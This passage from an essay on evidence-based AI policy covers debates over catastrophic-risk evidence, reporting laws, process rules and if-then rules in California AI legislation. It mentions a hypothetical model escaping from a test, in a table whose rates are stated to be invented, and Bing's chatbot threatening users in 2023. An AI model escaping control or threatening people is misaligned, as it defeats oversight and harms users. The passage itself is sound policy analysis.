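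In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took a more moderate position, arguing that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers want "highly committal policy". By mid-2025 the group was putting more weight on how governments could produce that evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also wanted evaluators to focus on marginal risk, which extends the idea of uplift to every kind of harm. This avoids blaming AI for dangers that already existed, but the laboratory trials showed how hard it can be to compare risk with and without AI.

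### How much a clean record proves

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in January 1986. Casper and colleagues count that record among the reasons engineers neglected warnings, but it was weak evidence of safety. Even if every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine launches in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

Hearing about no incidents is stronger evidence against a danger when people would expect to hear about many if the danger were real. If they would expect *n* on average, and incidents occur independently, the chance of hearing about none is *e*^(−*n*), where *e* is about 2.718. The rates below are invented, and each row covers four years.

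| Possible harm | Incidents expected in four years | Share that becomes known | Known incidents expected | Chance of hearing of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack with mass casualties, once in 20 years | 0.2 | All | 0.2 | 82% |
| Model escaping from a test, five times a year | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 37% |
| New kind of fraud, 1,000 times a year | 4,000 | 1 in 13 | 308 | Practically zero |

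If nobody had reported the new kind of fraud in four years, it would be safe to conclude that it was much rarer than 1,000 cases a year. The lack of a mass-casualty attack is much weaker evidence that such attacks are rare. Suppose someone initially thought the rate of these attacks was equally likely to be one every 20 years or one every 200. After four years without an attack, they should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 46%. Even that change is too large, because a year without an attack using the models of 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

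A reporting law could help most with the second row. If developers had to report every escape, the expected number of known incidents would rise from 1 to 20, and four years without a report would become strong evidence that escapes were rare. Lofgren's side therefore has as much reason as Wiener's to want a low threshold for reports.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that laws should rest on evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still express subtler prejudices that are harder to detect. Harms that have happened before get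 attention sooner than unprecedented ones, and companies that regulation would affect fund or conduct much of the research.

They also criticize Bommasani's group for leaving out the industry ties of five of its members. This is a reason to examine the group's claims carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because governments get better evidence through such rules.

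They list 15 such measures, including registration of large models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute for AI. SB 53, which consists almost entirely of process rules, has since added several in California.

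By 2025 the two sides largely agreed on process rules, since Bommasani's group also wanted testing, disclosure and monitoring. They still differed in emphasis, and the harder question of when a government may block a model remained open.

Casper and colleagues call their proposed measures "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without deciding which dangers are real. This works for registering a model or protecting a whistleblower, but a risk assessment requires somebody to decide which risks to assess. People can imagine more catastrophes than anyone has the resources to test for, and the proposal offers no rule for choosing among them.

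One possible rule is to run a test when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of damage, a $5 million trial would detect the danger 80% of the time, and the developer could then fix it cheaply. If the chance of the damage is one in 1,000, the trial prevents an expected $8 million of harm and is worth running. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to $800,000, which is less than the trial costs. The decision therefore depends on the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can check.

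Evaluators can reduce the problem, though not solve it, by requiring a described route from a model's ability to the harm, as OpenAI does, and by starting with tests that need few resources and could change a decision. They should postpone testing for a danger if the people worried about it can't describe a route, or name any observation that would make them less worried. The list of dangers to test would still be long, and it might omit a real one that nobody yet understands well enough to describe.

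### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harm

Lofgren's charge that hypothetical dangers were displacing real ones was already common. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. The worry is reasonable because attention and money are limited. It is also a claim about how people behave, and researchers have tested part of it.

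In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic ones.

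This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about discrimination or misinformation. It doesn't show what happens after years of such coverage, or how legislators and funders divide their time and money. A testing team has to divide its staff between harms, even though a person can easily worry about two at once.

California's fight over catastrophic AI risk did not stop the state from acting on present harms. According to Wiener, legislators began the 2024 session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still under consideration in August, including several on fake sexual images, election deception and automated discrimination. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills on what he called "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators might have passed more without the fight over catastrophic risk, but Wiener noted that some of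 the companies opposing SB 1047 were fighting the other bills too.

Money for research and testing is more likely to involve a trade-off between AI catastrophes and present harms. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the funding for work on catastrophes would otherwise have gone to present harms, rather than outside AI safety altogether.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice California faced the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may write rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before any protection against it. The dilemma is harder for AI than for most technologies because a model's abilities can improve faster than researchers can complete a trial.

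An if-then rule could ease the dispute by letting people agree on a response before they agree on how likely the danger is. A sceptic and a pessimist might both accept that if a model helps novices complete dangerous laboratory work, then its developer must add stronger safeguards. The sceptic has little reason to object because he expects the rule never to apply. Bommasani's group favours such rules, and developers already use them in their own policies.

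An if-then rule needs a test for its condition, but there may be no test yet for the danger it addresses. Its writers then have to decide who bears the burden of proof. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and left the attorney general to show in court that they had not. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's policy put the burden on the developer instead. This did little harm because the company still released the model. If a law did the same with a ban on release, a developer could be barred from releasing a harmless model because nobody had invented a test to show that it was harmless.
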